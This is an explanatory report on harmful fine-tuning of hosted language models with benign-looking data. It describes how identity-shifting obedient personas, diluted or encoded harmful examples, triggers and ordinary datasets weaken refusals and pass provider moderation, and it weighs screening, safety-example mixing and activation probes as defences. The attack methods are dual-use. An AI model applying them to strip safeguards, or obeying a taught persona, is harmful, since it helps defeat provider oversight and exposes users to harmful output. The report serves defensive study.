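# Harmful fine-tuning with benign-looking data: the main variants and what a provider can screen for

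## How hosted fine-tuning works and where a provider can check it

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. A law firm might do it to get drafts in its house style, and a retailer might do it to sort complaints into its own categories. AI companies sell this as a service called hosted fine-tuning. The customer uploads example conversations, and the company trains the model, keeps the resulting weights (the numbers that determine the model's output) on its own machines, and lets the customer send requests to the fine-tuned model.

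Before releasing a model, developers train it to refuse harmful requests and follow the provider's rules, a process called safety alignment. Later fine-tuning can weaken that alignment, whether or not the customer intends it, and this is usually called harmful fine-tuning. A provider that reads the upload has a fair chance of catching the crude form, in which the examples pair harmful requests with harmful answers. Harmful fine-tuning is harder to catch when nothing in the upload looks harmful. The harm may then come from a persona that the examples teach, the side effects of an ordinary task dataset, the choice of harmless examples, content disguised from the filter, or mildly bad answers that affect the model's behavior far beyond their subject.

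### Refusals and the training objective

A model trained only to predict the next word of a text doesn't reliably refuse any kind of request. Developers train it to refuse mainly in two ways. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good responses, and the good response to a harmful request is a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The weights that produce refusals also produce everything else the model writes, so there is no separate refusal component that a developer could lock.

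Supervised fine-tuning, the default method at OpenAI, changes those same weights. Google Cloud describes it as adjusting them "to minimize the difference between its predictions and the actual labels", the labels being the customer's answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, give the objective in full. Each of the m uploaded examples has a system prompt s (standing instructions that precede the conversation), a user message u, and the answer a that the customer wants. If θ stands for the weights of the aligned model, training looks for the change Δθ that makes this sum as small as possible:

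Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ), with i running from 1 to m

Here p is the probability that the changed model assigns to the uploaded answer. A one-word answer adds about 4.6 to the sum if the model gives it a probability of 1%, and about 0.7 if the probability is 50%. Training adjusts the weights, batch by batch, to reduce the sum, which makes the uploaded answers more likely.

The training loss is summed over only the uploaded examples. A harmful request that the model refused before fine-tuning isn't included unless the customer uploaded it with a refusal. A weight change that makes the model comply with that request therefore doesn't increase the loss, and training will tend to make the change if it also makes the uploaded answers slightly more likely. Because the objective has no term for either removing or preserving refusals, even ordinary task data can weaken them somewhat by accident.

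In their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), Huang, Hu and colleagues show the effect on Llama-2-7B, a small open model. They did the safety alignment themselves so that they would have the alignment examples, then fine-tuned the model to classify the sentiment of sentences, mixing in varying shares of harmful examples. As that share rose, the model fit its old alignment examples less well. When they trained on purely harmful data, the model also fit harmful examples it had never seen, so it had learned something more general than the uploaded answers. Mixing in harmful examples barely reduced accuracy on the sentiment task, so a customer who tested only that task would find that the model worked.

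Huang and colleagues give two reasons why providers usually do not repeat safety alignment after every fine-tuning job. Alignment datasets are large, so repeating it for each customer would cost too much, and the extra training may harm the specialised performance that the customer paid for.

### One job and four points of control

OpenAI's service gives the clearest view of a job from start to finish. The customer uploads a file of at least ten conversations, one per line, picks a base model and a training method, and starts the job. One customer posted the log of a job on OpenAI's forum under the title *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. Validating the files took seven seconds and training took about 47 minutes. Before the customer could use the finished model, OpenAI's system began to evaluate it against the company's usage policies. The evaluation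 itself broke down, and the job failed after the third attempt. Normally the customer receives an identifier for the new model and can send it requests like any other model.

A provider can intervene at four points: the data, the training run, the finished model, and the conversations people later have with it.

The provider can refuse the upload at the data stage. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a scan for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the scan finds such content above a set severity, which the customer cannot adjust, the job fails before training begins. OpenAI has a comparable check that can reject a file for containing too many examples that violate its usage policies or for attempting to create outputs that would violate them, according to a rejection message that a customer copied into the forum thread *Fine-tuning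 blocked*. The second ground is wider because it covers what the examples would teach as well as what they contain. The customer protested that the file was clean and that OpenAI's own moderation model had flagged none of it, but an outsider cannot tell whether the rejection was correct.

The provider also runs the training, so it can, for instance, mix refusals into the customer's data or limit how far the weights move. Customers can usually adjust a few settings. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists three: the number of passes over the data, the size of the training steps, and the number of parameters that training can alter. Microsoft's two evaluations happen before and after training and don't change how it proceeds.

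A provider can run a post-training safety test by sending the new model a set of harmful requests before the customer gets it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists 13 test categories, including hate, violence, self-harm instructions and advice on illicit acts. Each category has a pass threshold, and if the model misses any of them, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which category failed. Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and withholds it if the rate of harmful answers is too high. It records only whether the model is deployable, which is good for the customer's privacy but leaves little to review if a problem is discovered months later.

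Users' conversations with the fine-tuned model are the last point where a provider can intervene or notice behaviour that stayed dormant during testing. Microsoft filters requests and answers in real time for both base and fine-tuned models. A separate system monitors for recurring patterns of abuse and can send samples for automated and sometimes human review. Microsoft allows some customers to opt out of human review.

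### What each side controls and sees

In security research, a threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker and a defender can do. In the one that fits hosted fine-tuning, the customer controls the data and afterwards can access only the served model. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) class this as black-box access to a fine-tuning interface, as distinct from editing weights directly or publishing a tampered add-on for others to download. For models it serves this way, Microsoft lets customers use and delete their fine-tuned version but not download it.

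The provider controls or can inspect everything else: the algorithm, the uploaded data, the weights before and after training and, within the limits of its privacy commitments, the later conversations. But it has no direct knowledge of what the customer wants the model for.

In their survey, Huang and colleagues describe two kinds of customer. One uploads harmful examples without noticing, or without the means to filter them, which they consider the more common case. The other does it on purpose, perhaps to get harmful answers or to embarrass the provider, which would struggle to deny responsibility for text its own servers produced. They write p for the share of harmful examples in an upload and allow p to be zero, so that purely benign fine-tuning is a special case of the same problem. A provider can't observe p, only the share of examples its filter flags, which for benign-looking data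 is at or near zero whatever the customer intends.

### The measures, and the explicit-harm baseline

To test whether fine-tuning has weakened a model's safeguards, researchers give it the same harmful requests before and after and have a judge score the answers. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 requests, thirty for each of 11 categories of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit. Their judge was GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. It used the policy, the request and a scoring guide to score each answer from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that score 5, so it excludes answers that score 4.

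The attack success rate, a related measure, is the share of harmful test requests that the fine-tuned model fulfils, as scored by a stated judge. The rate depends a good deal on the judge. Huang and colleagues used a classifier that labels each answer either harmful or not harmful. If one model scores 80% and another 60%, but with different judges and different requests, the scores do not show which model is more dangerous. Comparisons within a single study are much more reliable.

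All three figures describe the model. Evaluating a provider's check also requires the false positive rate, the share of legitimate fine-tuning jobs that the check wrongly flags. At a rate of 1%, a service that handles 10,000 legitimate jobs a month would wrongly flag 100 of them. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, reported one such case to Microsoft. Ayala's organisation was building a classifier and needed violent text among its training examples. The data check correctly recognised that text and rejected the job because of it, although the job was legitimate. The test on the finished model can also go wrong. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer whose data concerned plans for data analysis reported that a job had failed at OpenAI, although the same dataset and settings had passed before. According to a reply,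 OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this.

Fine-tuning on openly harmful data is the standard baseline for everything that follows. Qi and colleagues took 10, 50 or 100 examples from a public collection of harmful conversations, checked by hand that each was harmful, and made sure that none overlapped with the test requests. They then used these examples to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's hosted service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta.

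| Model | Harmfulness rate before | After 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, took GPT-3.5 Turbo from refusing nearly every harmful request to answering nearly every one. Its average harmfulness score rose from 1.13 to 4.75, and Llama's rose from 1.06 to 3.58. The system prompt cannot explain the rise, because each model had the same one before and after. Ninety more examples had little further effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which suggests that the model was not learning new harmful skills one at a time. Qi and colleagues conclude that safety training of that period had made only relatively surface-level changes to the models.

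As far as the researchers could tell, none of this triggered the safeguards on OpenAI's service. A better filter could have caught the hundred explicitly harmful examples, since their GPT-4 judge gave all of them the worst score. Explicitly harmful data is therefore the kind a provider can hope to catch by reading it.

Both models are now several generations old, and the exact percentages apply only to them. In 2026, Li and colleagues ran a range of fine-tuning attacks under uniform conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise or fall steadily with its size. A provider would have to test its own models to know how vulnerable they are.

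### Who offers the service in late 2026

OpenAI, whose service supplied half of that baseline, is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it closed fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will be unable to start new self-serve jobs. Existing fine-tuned models will stay available until OpenAI retires their base models, which is due on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions. In its notices, OpenAI gives no reason for the closure and does not mention misuse.

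Microsoft still offers fine-tuning, and in April 2026 it was advising customers on reinforcement fine-tuning (Microsoft, 2026). In this method, the customer supplies a grader, a program or model that scores answers, and training favours answers that score well. This leaves much less uploaded text for a filter to check. Microsoft's description of its data check is older and refers to GPT-4o and GPT-4. The company's data-privacy terms, revised in October 2025, still include the safety evaluation of fine-tuned models.

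Google lets customers tune Gemini models, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, and, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, open models such as Gemma 4. Its overview of Gemini tuning explains how to measure the quality of the result but mentions no safety check on the data or the tuned model. Google may well run such checks without publishing them. The safeguards it does describe apply to conversations. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes a non-configurable layer of protection against child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text. Google Cloud also runs automated classifiers to detect abuse and may log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, though customers with a certain type of contract are exempt from the logging by default. Google describes this monitoring for its generative AI services in general and does not mention tuned models specifically.

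Amazon sells fine-tuning through Bedrock, its platform for AI models (AWS, *Submit a model customization job for fine-tuning*). AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes classifiers that look for harmful content in requests and answers, and adds that these "may include" models fine-tuned on Bedrock. The edition for Amazon's European cloud is even vaguer. In it, AWS reserves the right to use automated detection and makes customers responsible for the data they put in. A customer cannot tell from such wording whether anyone is monitoring a given fine-tuned model.

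Thinking Machines Lab, a newer company, gives customers more control. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes Tinker as a service that runs the hardware while customers train open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to VentureBeat, customers also control the training loop and the loss function, which defines the training objective. Much of the second point of control therefore passes to the customer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) sets conditions on the use of the company's own models, including modified versions, and also applies on Tinker. The policy gives the company grounds to act against a customer, but it does not detect misuse. A customer turned away by Tinker could also train an open-weight model on other hardware, so a check on Tinker protects less than the same check on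 a model that never leaves its provider.

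## What it means for training data to look benign

A provider that screens uploads has to decide what counts as benign, and researchers use that word for at least four properties. Data can be harmless in content, meaning that no request seeks anything harmful and no answer supplies it. It can be filter-approved, meaning only that a particular moderation tool flagged nothing. It can be typical, meaning that the original model might well have given the same answers. And it can be harmless in effect, meaning that a model trained on it refuses harmful requests as reliably as before. Providers care most about the effect, but before training they can measure only the other three properties, and none of those guarantees a harmless effect.

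### Content, approval, typicality and effect

*SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for how well safety alignment survives later fine-tuning, defines a benign dataset by its content. The dataset has no overlap with a set of harmful content, consists of ordinary or domain-specific examples, and is used for standard supervised training. The benchmark measures any loss of safety separately. This separation is sensible, because if a dataset counted as benign only when training on it preserved safety, "benign fine-tuning weakened the model" would be a contradiction.

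Content is harder to judge than it sounds because a harmless task can involve harmful text. Ayala's classifier, for instance, needed violent passages to learn from, so a rule against violent words would reject its training file. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) call an interaction benign if both the user and the model follow the provider's usage policies. By that standard, asking a model to classify or translate a violent passage is benign. OpenAI's guidelines at the time allowed this as long as the answer added no significant new information.

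Work on attacks often uses "benign" to describe data that passes a moderation filter. Huang and colleagues divide attacks into those that use harmful data and those that use benign data, and they note that benign data such as mathematics or code naturally gets past moderation. They therefore classify fine-tuning on insecure code (programs with security holes) as a benign-data attack. This usage is defensible in the study of filters, because it picks out exactly the uploads that a filter lets through. But it will mislead readers who take "benign" to mean innocent, because an answer that hides a security hole in a user's program isn't harmless.

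*Attack via Overfitting* (2025) addresses the objection that its data was not truly benign. The researchers reworked the data to resemble an ordinary customer's project and showed it to five people who work with language models. None of them found it suspicious, but models trained on it still fulfilled most harmful test requests. So the five reviewers would have approved the file, which is the human equivalent of passing a software filter.

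Typicality has a better claim to predict the effect. Davies and colleagues call an example "unsuspicious" if the model, before fine-tuning, would have given its answer with sufficiently high probability. Such answers add little to the training loss, so one might expect training to leave the weights almost alone. There is a special case in which this holds on average. Suppose the uploaded answers are a random sample of what the original model would say. The gradient, which sets the direction of the first weight change, then averages out to zero, because the probabilities of all possible answers a always add up to 1:

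Σₐ p(a | s, u; θ) ∇ log p(a | s, u; θ) = ∇ Σₐ p(a | s, u; θ) = ∇ 1 = 0

A customer can teach the model something new using only answers it was likely to give anyway, by choosing which answer goes with which request. Davies and colleagues showed that a fine-tuned model can convey harmful information even when every training example meets their definitions of benign and unsuspicious.

Whether data is harmless in effect depends on the model and the training as well as the file. Alpaca is a public collection of general instructions and answers that was not assembled to weaken models. Yet in 2023 tests by Qi and colleagues, one pass over it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three small, newer models on a cleaned version of Alpaca and saw almost no change. The models, training settings and tests all differed,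 so the results don't conflict, but nobody can certify the file as harmless for every model and training setup. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), which covers 138 fine-tuned models of up to 32 billion parameters, also contrasts benign fine-tuning that weakens refusals with benign fine-tuning that does not.

Wang and colleagues also give the clearest example of harmless content with a harmful effect. They collected harmless requests that the original model tended to refuse by mistake, and paired each with a harmless answer. Training on these pairs teaches the model to answer instead of refusing, and the change can carry over to requests it should refuse. Llama Guard, a moderation model from Meta, flagged none of these examples and 0.6% of the cleaned Alpaca dataset. After training on the pairs, Llama-3.1-8B had an average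 harmfulness score of 2.82 on the scale from 1 to 5 on a standard set of harmful requests, against 1.13 after training on the cleaned Alpaca. Training on openly harmful data, all of which Llama Guard flagged, produced a score of 4.64. A provider could not have used Llama Guard's flags to tell which of the two harmless-looking datasets would do damage.

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) define harm by each training example's effect on the model. They found that after benign fine-tuning, Llama3-8B could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but was more likely to comply with both. They therefore score each example by how strongly the model's internal activations on it point towards compliance. Their formula divides a benign dataset into a harmful part and a benign part, so it uses "benign" in two senses, first for how the data looks and then for its effect on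 the model.

### How much depends on the filter

Whether training data passes moderation depends on the moderation tool as well as the data. Qi and colleagues showed how much the tool matters by running several on the hundred explicitly harmful examples from their baseline experiment.

| Moderation tool (2023) | Harmful requests flagged | Harmful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation API | 17% | 21% |
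| Perspective API | 4% | 17% |
| Detoxify | 6% | 27% |

The GPT-4 judge flagged all one hundred examples, while the filter on OpenAI's fine-tuning service flagged none. Qi and colleagues suspect that this filter was set to be more cautious about flagging than the public tool. If benign data were defined as data that OpenAI's service accepted, all one hundred examples would count as benign.

Much of the gap probably arises because the tools detect different things. Perspective and Detoxify detect toxic language, and a polite request for help with fraud may contain none but would still break the usage policy that the GPT-4 judge applied. The gap also depends on the threshold. Qi and colleagues counted an example as flagged by Perspective or Detoxify only if it scored 0.7 or more, and a lower cutoff would flag at least as many examples.

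Every example in the comparison was harmful, so it measures only how many harmful examples each tool missed. A tool that flagged everything would have matched the GPT-4 judge. A provider therefore can't learn from the comparison how many honest customers a stricter filter would turn away. A stricter filter also wouldn't have solved the whole problem, since even the GPT-4 judge passed the examples that taught a model an obedient identity.

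These tools are now three years old, and Llama Guard's perfect score on openly harmful data suggests that newer tools detect such data much better. But their results still depend on how the harmful text is presented. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that two current guard models, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, blocked far fewer harmful examples when the harmful text was placed inside otherwise harmless ones. The paper presents this as a stress test and does not claim that it would defeat every detector.

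After judging individual examples, a provider also has to decide whether to accept the whole file. OpenAI rejects a file with "too many" violating examples, which implies that a file with a few can pass. If two papers both report that their data passed moderation, the two datasets may therefore have met quite different standards.

### Cases on which the definitions disagree

Suppose two customers upload the same file. Its requests are harmless, but the original model tends to refuse them, as it did with 34.2% of the requests in Wang and colleagues' dataset. One customer runs a pharmacy helpline and wants a model that will discuss ordinary doses, while the other wants a model that answers anything. If they train with the same settings, they get the same model, apart from random variation. Intent cannot be a property of the data, because the file's content, typicality and effect are the same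 for both customers.

Researchers disagree about whether the pharmacy's upload is an attack. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, describe harmful fine-tuning as injecting malicious samples to make a model misbehave in a targeted way, which excludes the pharmacy. Huang and colleagues include it by using the term "unintentional attackers", and *SPQR* similarly uses "unintentional adversary". The terms are awkward, but the wider usage is better for a provider deciding whether to release a model, because an operator's good intentions don't make users any safer. Qi and colleagues, for example, imagine a chatbot for high-school students whose operator trusts the original model's safeguards and never checks whether they survived fine-tuning.

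The customer's intent matters more when the provider decides how to respond. An honest customer will probably welcome a warning and accept a model retrained with some refusals mixed into the data, while a hostile one may return with a different file. Most of the evidence for telling them apart is outside the uploaded file, such as a run of rejected jobs or the customer's later requests to the model.

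A published false positive rate also depends partly on what the researchers mean by "benign". *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tests an AI agent that reads the uploaded data, questions the model before and after training, and assigns a risk score. The researchers labelled jobs using Alpaca and a Kashmiri dataset as benign, but the agent sometimes gave such jobs high scores. They acknowledge that it sometimes had reason to, because the Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were neither very helpful nor coherent. Such a flag is a false positive if "benign" describes the customer's purpose, but correct if it describes the effect on the model.

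A file that is 99% harmless can look benign because a reviewer who reads only a small sample is likely to miss the harmful examples. In a file of 1,000 examples, the remaining 1% is ten, and in 2023 ten openly harmful examples on their own were enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. A reviewer who reads twenty examples at random has about an 18% chance of seeing any of the ten (1 − 0.99²⁰), and would have to read roughly 300 to have a 95% chance. Egler and colleagues built a file with 1% adversarial data and confirmed that the resulting model gave harmful answers. Their agent tended to miss the problem when it sampled individual lines, but succeeded once other models had summarised the whole file chunk by chunk.

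A file with ten harmful examples is harmful by content, however small their share, and a provider can repair it by finding and deleting them. Deleting a few examples may not repair a file of ordinary data that weakens refusals. Zhang and colleagues attribute the model's growing compliance to the cumulative effect of all the training examples, although some contribute more than others. Calling both files "mostly benign" obscures the fact that the second may contain no harmful examples.

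A computer security course needs flawed code so that students can learn to recognise it. A training file based on the course would pair requests for vulnerable programs with vulnerable programs. A filter for violence or hate would find nothing, and the original model might well have written the same code for a teacher. Egler and colleagues count this kind of dataset as benign because training on it does not cause misbehaviour in unrelated areas. They add that it could be harmful in some contexts, since an adversary might use the model to obtain exploits.

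If someone deletes the teaching context but leaves the code unchanged, the file becomes the kind of insecure-code data that Huang and colleagues also call benign, in their case because filters pass it. The user in the original file asked for flawed code, while the user in the edited file trusted the assistant and was given flawed code anyway. Scanning only the answers or counting security holes can't distinguish the two files.

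### The variants, and what a reader could see

The table below sorts the variants by where the harm lies. The last column assumes a reviewer who knows the subject, reads every example carefully, and sees only the file. An upload can fit more than one row, for example if it trains a model to reveal concealed content only when the user's request contains a particular cue, called a trigger. One row covers data such as strings of numbers written by a misaligned model, which can pass on some of that model's behaviour to another model trained on them.

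| Variant | Where the harm lies | Could a careful reader see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit-harm data | In the requests and answers | Yes |
| Identity-shifting data | In the obedient persona that the examples teach | Usually, by considering what the examples teach; no single line need look harmful |
| Ordinary data | In a side effect of training | No |
| Selected benign data | In the choice or arrangement of harmless examples | Rarely |
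| Concealed content, encoded | In text whose meaning the filter misses | Often that the text is odd, less often what it means |
| Concealed content, embedded or diluted | In a few passages among many harmless ones | Yes, on reaching them |
| Data with a trigger | In behaviour that appears only with the cue | Sometimes, if the cue is conspicuous |
| Mildly bad data | In the spread of bad behaviour beyond its original subject | The flaws, yes; the spread, no |
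| Meaningless data from a misaligned model | In statistical traces of the model that wrote it | No |

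## Data that gives the model an obedient identity

Identity-shifting data is a set of harmless examples that teach a model a new persona that puts obedience first. In some examples, the model introduces itself under the new identity. In others, it affirms that it follows instructions and then carries out an everyday request. Unlike explicit-harm data, these examples show only a general willingness to obey, which the model then extends to harmful requests that don't appear in the data.

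The persona resembles the characters that chatbot users invent to try to make a model break its rules. Such a role-play prompt lasts for one conversation and does not change the model's weights, so the model's safety training still works against it. Qi and colleagues, who wrote the first identity-shifting dataset in 2023, gave the persona's system prompt to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat before any fine-tuning. Both models had a harmfulness rate of 0%, and the prompt often triggered refusals. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had prepared its model for such role-play.

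Some models are less resistant. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a system prompt that told it to accept harmful requests, and it accepted 76.1% of them without any fine-tuning. Screening uploads for obedient personas would achieve little with such a model, because a customer could get most of the effect from a prompt.

### What ten examples did

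Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples by hand, without toxic or sensitive vocabulary, and fine-tuned both models on them for different lengths of time.

| Model | Harmfulness rate before | After short training | After medium training | After long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 7.3% | 49.1% | 87.3% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0% | 54.2% | 72.1% | 68.2% |

At its worst, GPT-3.5 Turbo did about as badly as it had after ten openly harmful examples (88.8%). But it reached that level only after long training, whereas the effect of openly harmful examples depended little on training length. A provider could therefore have prevented most of the damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo, though not to Llama, by limiting how often a job could repeat a tiny file.

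Later tests suggest that the effect is less dependable than these figures imply. *Attack via Overfitting* reports that reordering the same ten examples cut the attack success rate on Llama-2 from 78% to 8% in the most extreme case. It concludes that the persona cannot be the whole explanation, since reordering leaves the meaning of the file unchanged. But the size of the drop is puzzling, because the paper reports using the original settings, under which every weight update on Llama-2 drew on all ten examples at once. Their order should therefore have made almost no difference. Either the settings differed in practice or results vary a good deal from run to run.

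The same researchers then trained ten models on reordered identity data. The attack success rate averaged 32% and was generally lower for the stronger models, at 16% for GPT-4.1 and 11% for GPT-4o, compared with about 50% for Llama-2 and Qwen2.5-7B. Their judge counted only answers detailed enough to act on, so these rates aren't comparable with those in the table. Shuffling every upload is easy for a provider and may help, but a model that still fulfils half of all harmful requests is unfit for release.

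### Plain prompts and the persona's own prompt

Qi and colleagues tested their models in conditions that favoured the persona, with its system prompt in place and each harmful request addressed to it by name, as in the training examples. They did the same before training, so the prompt and name alone do not explain the rise in harmful answers. But the test could not show how the model would respond without them, and a provider's standard post-training safety test also omits them. That test would detect a loss of refusals across all conversations, but the model might pass if it had stopped refusing only when the persona was present, in which case the persona's prompt would work much like a trigger.

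Egler and colleagues reproduced the experiment on a slightly later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. One of their audits made the missing comparison by running the same harmful requests under different system prompts. After fine-tuning, 84% of the model's answers were harmful with the persona's prompt and 10% with an ordinary assistant prompt. Before fine-tuning, the model gave no harmful answers under either prompt.

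Most of the damage depended on the persona's prompt, but some of it spread to plain prompts. A strict test with plain prompts would have detected the rise from 0% to 10%, but understated the worst case by a factor of eight. The uploaded training file contains the system prompts, so the provider can run its safety test once with a plain prompt and again with each distinct system prompt from the file. Egler and colleagues' figures come from a single fine-tuned model, so the gap between plain and persona prompts may well differ in other models.

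Zhao and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the gap. They trained 120 models, covering four behaviours, 15 system prompts and two small base models. Before each run they measured how far the system prompt moved the model from its default persona, the helpful assistant it presents when nobody has told it to be anything else. If μ(s) is the model's average internal activation under system prompt s, over 10,000 web texts, and μ(s₀) is the average under the default prompt, the distance is

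d(s) = 1 − cos(μ(s), μ(s₀)),

averaged over several layers. After training, they calculated how narrowly the new behaviour had stuck to its prompt:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts.

For Egler and colleagues' model, with only one other prompt to average, narrowness would be 84 − 10 = 74 percentage points. Across the 120 models, narrowness rose with the training prompt's distance from the usual assistant, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Behaviour taught under a prompt closer to the usual assistant tended to spread more to other prompts. A prompt that tells the model it is no longer an AI assistant is presumably far from that default, which would explain why most of the harm was confined to it.

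That is an extrapolation, because none of the four behaviours studied (mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering users and gaming coding tests) involved giving up refusals. Zhao and colleagues also found that when they had trained a model under the default prompt in an earlier stage, behaviour it later learned under other prompts spread more widely. When both stages taught the model to mention goblins, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. A provider therefore can't assume that a persona will stay as contained in a model that has already been fine-tuned.

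Evidence from Llama-2 is compatible with Egler and colleagues' result, though it looks different at first. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 on Qi and colleagues' ten examples with and without the system prompt, and the harmfulness score hardly differed between the two. They left the prompt out of training, whereas Egler and colleagues trained with it and left it out only in testing. Without a distinctive system prompt during training, the model had less to associate its new behaviour with. Together, the results suggest that a provider gains little by simply deleting the persona's system prompt from an upload.

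### What changes inside the model

Leong and colleagues tested whether identity-shifting data and explicit-harm data damage a model in the same way. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten openly harmful examples and another on the ten identity examples. The average harmfulness score of both copies rose from almost 1 to about 4.5 out of 5, so a difference in harmfulness doesn't by itself explain any internal differences between them. They then divided a normal refusal into three stages: detecting that a request is harmful, beginning the answer as a refusal, and completing the answer without switching to harmful content.

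| Stage of a refusal | After explicit-harm data | After identity-shifting data |
|---|---|---|
| Registering the harm | The signal weakens in the upper layers | Almost unchanged |
| Beginning to refuse | Refusal words become much less likely | Refusal words become less likely, but by a smaller margin |
| Completing the refusal | Often fails | Fails more often |

To study the first stage, they built a probe, a simple test applied to the model's internal activations. They averaged the activations for harmful requests, subtracted the average for harmless ones, and used the difference as a direction:

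d = mean(x for harmful requests) − mean(x for harmless requests).

The further a new request's activations x lie along d, the more strongly the probe classifies the request as harmful. In the original model, harmful and harmless requests were clearly separable from about layer 14 of 32 onward. In the copy trained on explicit harm, the separation dropped sharply after layer 19. In the identity-trained copy, it stayed close to the original model's throughout. That copy complied with harmful requests even though the probe could still identify them as harmful from its activations.

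Fine-tuning on explicitly harmful data shifted the model's activations much more for harmful requests than for harmless ones, while fine-tuning on identity data shifted both by about the same amount, as one would expect from data that teaches general obedience and never mentions harm.

For the second stage, the researchers looked at logits, the scores a model gives to possible next words before converting them into probabilities. Explicit-harm data lowered the scores of common refusal openings by 7.0 on average, and identity data lowered them by 3.9. A drop of 7.0 makes a word about 1,100 times (e⁷) less likely relative to a word whose score stays the same, and a drop of 3.9 makes it about 50 times less likely. Both kinds of data raised the scores of compliant openings by about 4. The effect of identity data thus depended less on suppressing refusals, although in both copies the push towards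 compliance in the upper layers outweighed the refusal signals from lower layers.

To test the third stage, Leong and colleagues wrote the beginning of a refusal into the answer and let the model continue. Both copies often went on to give harmful content. Even after a refusal of up to 50 tokens (words or parts of words), they produced unsafe answers at around half the rate they did without it, and the identity-trained copy did worse than the other. A system prompt urging safe behaviour helped only slightly. A provider therefore cannot repair such a model by forcing its answers to start with a refusal.

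A probe built on the original model still distinguished harmful requests in both fine-tuned copies at layers 14 to 16. This signal may be more useful, because a hosted provider could read it while the fine-tuned model is in use and block a request even when the model would comply. The evidence comes from one small model from 2023, and Leong and colleagues propose this kind of monitor but did not build one. They are less hopeful about defences that steer a model's activations towards refusal, because the upper layers of their fine-tuned copies tended to override signals from earlier layers.

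### Adding refusals to the training data

If the model still recognizes harm, adding a few training examples that pair harmful requests with refusals might make it much safer. Qi and colleagues had already tried adding such safety examples to the ten identity examples used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. Three safety examples cut the harmfulness rate from 87.3% to 43.3%, five cut it to 40.0%, and ten cut it to 13.0%.

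Explicit-harm data needed more safety examples. With a hundred harmful examples in the file, ten safety examples left the rate at 72.1% and a hundred left it at 23.0%. So even at equal proportions, the refusals worked somewhat better against the persona than against explicit harm. This agrees with Leong and colleagues' finding but only weakly supports it, because the files differed in size and training length and the model was different.

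A provider can add safety examples to every job without having to decide whether the customer is honest, but it still needs to test the result. Even with the added examples, the model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 13.0% of harmful requests, while the original gave none. Qi and colleagues didn't measure how the added refusals affect the tasks that customers pay for. Adding ten refusals to a file of ten examples makes them half the training data, and a customer teaching a house style from a small file might notice the effect.

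### How the persona became detectable

None of the tools that Qi and colleagues tried in 2023 flagged any of the ten examples. Even their GPT-4 judge passed them all, because its task was to decide whether an answer broke the usage policy, and none did.

By 2025 a fairly small model could detect obedient-identity data. *Attack via Overfitting* reports a test in which GPT-4.1-mini screened fine-tuning data using a prompt written for that task, which listed several kinds of implicit harm to look for. The model flagged the identity data and correctly identified its purpose as making a model answer any question. It gave ordinary benign data the lowest harm score. This was still pointwise screening, meaning that the model judged each example by itself. It could work because the data has to state the obedient persona, and individual examples do so quite openly.

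Both the screening model and its instructions had changed since 2023, so the test can't show which mattered more. Egler and colleagues' results suggest that the instructions mattered a lot. They hid the ten identity examples among 990 from HelpSteer, a public dataset of helpful answers, and ran the file through OpenAI's latest moderation model at the time. It flagged some of the HelpSteer examples, including a harmless reflection on death, but none of the ten. It flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer as a whole. A classifier for violence or hate will not detect an obedient persona, however accurate it becomes, because the text contains neither.

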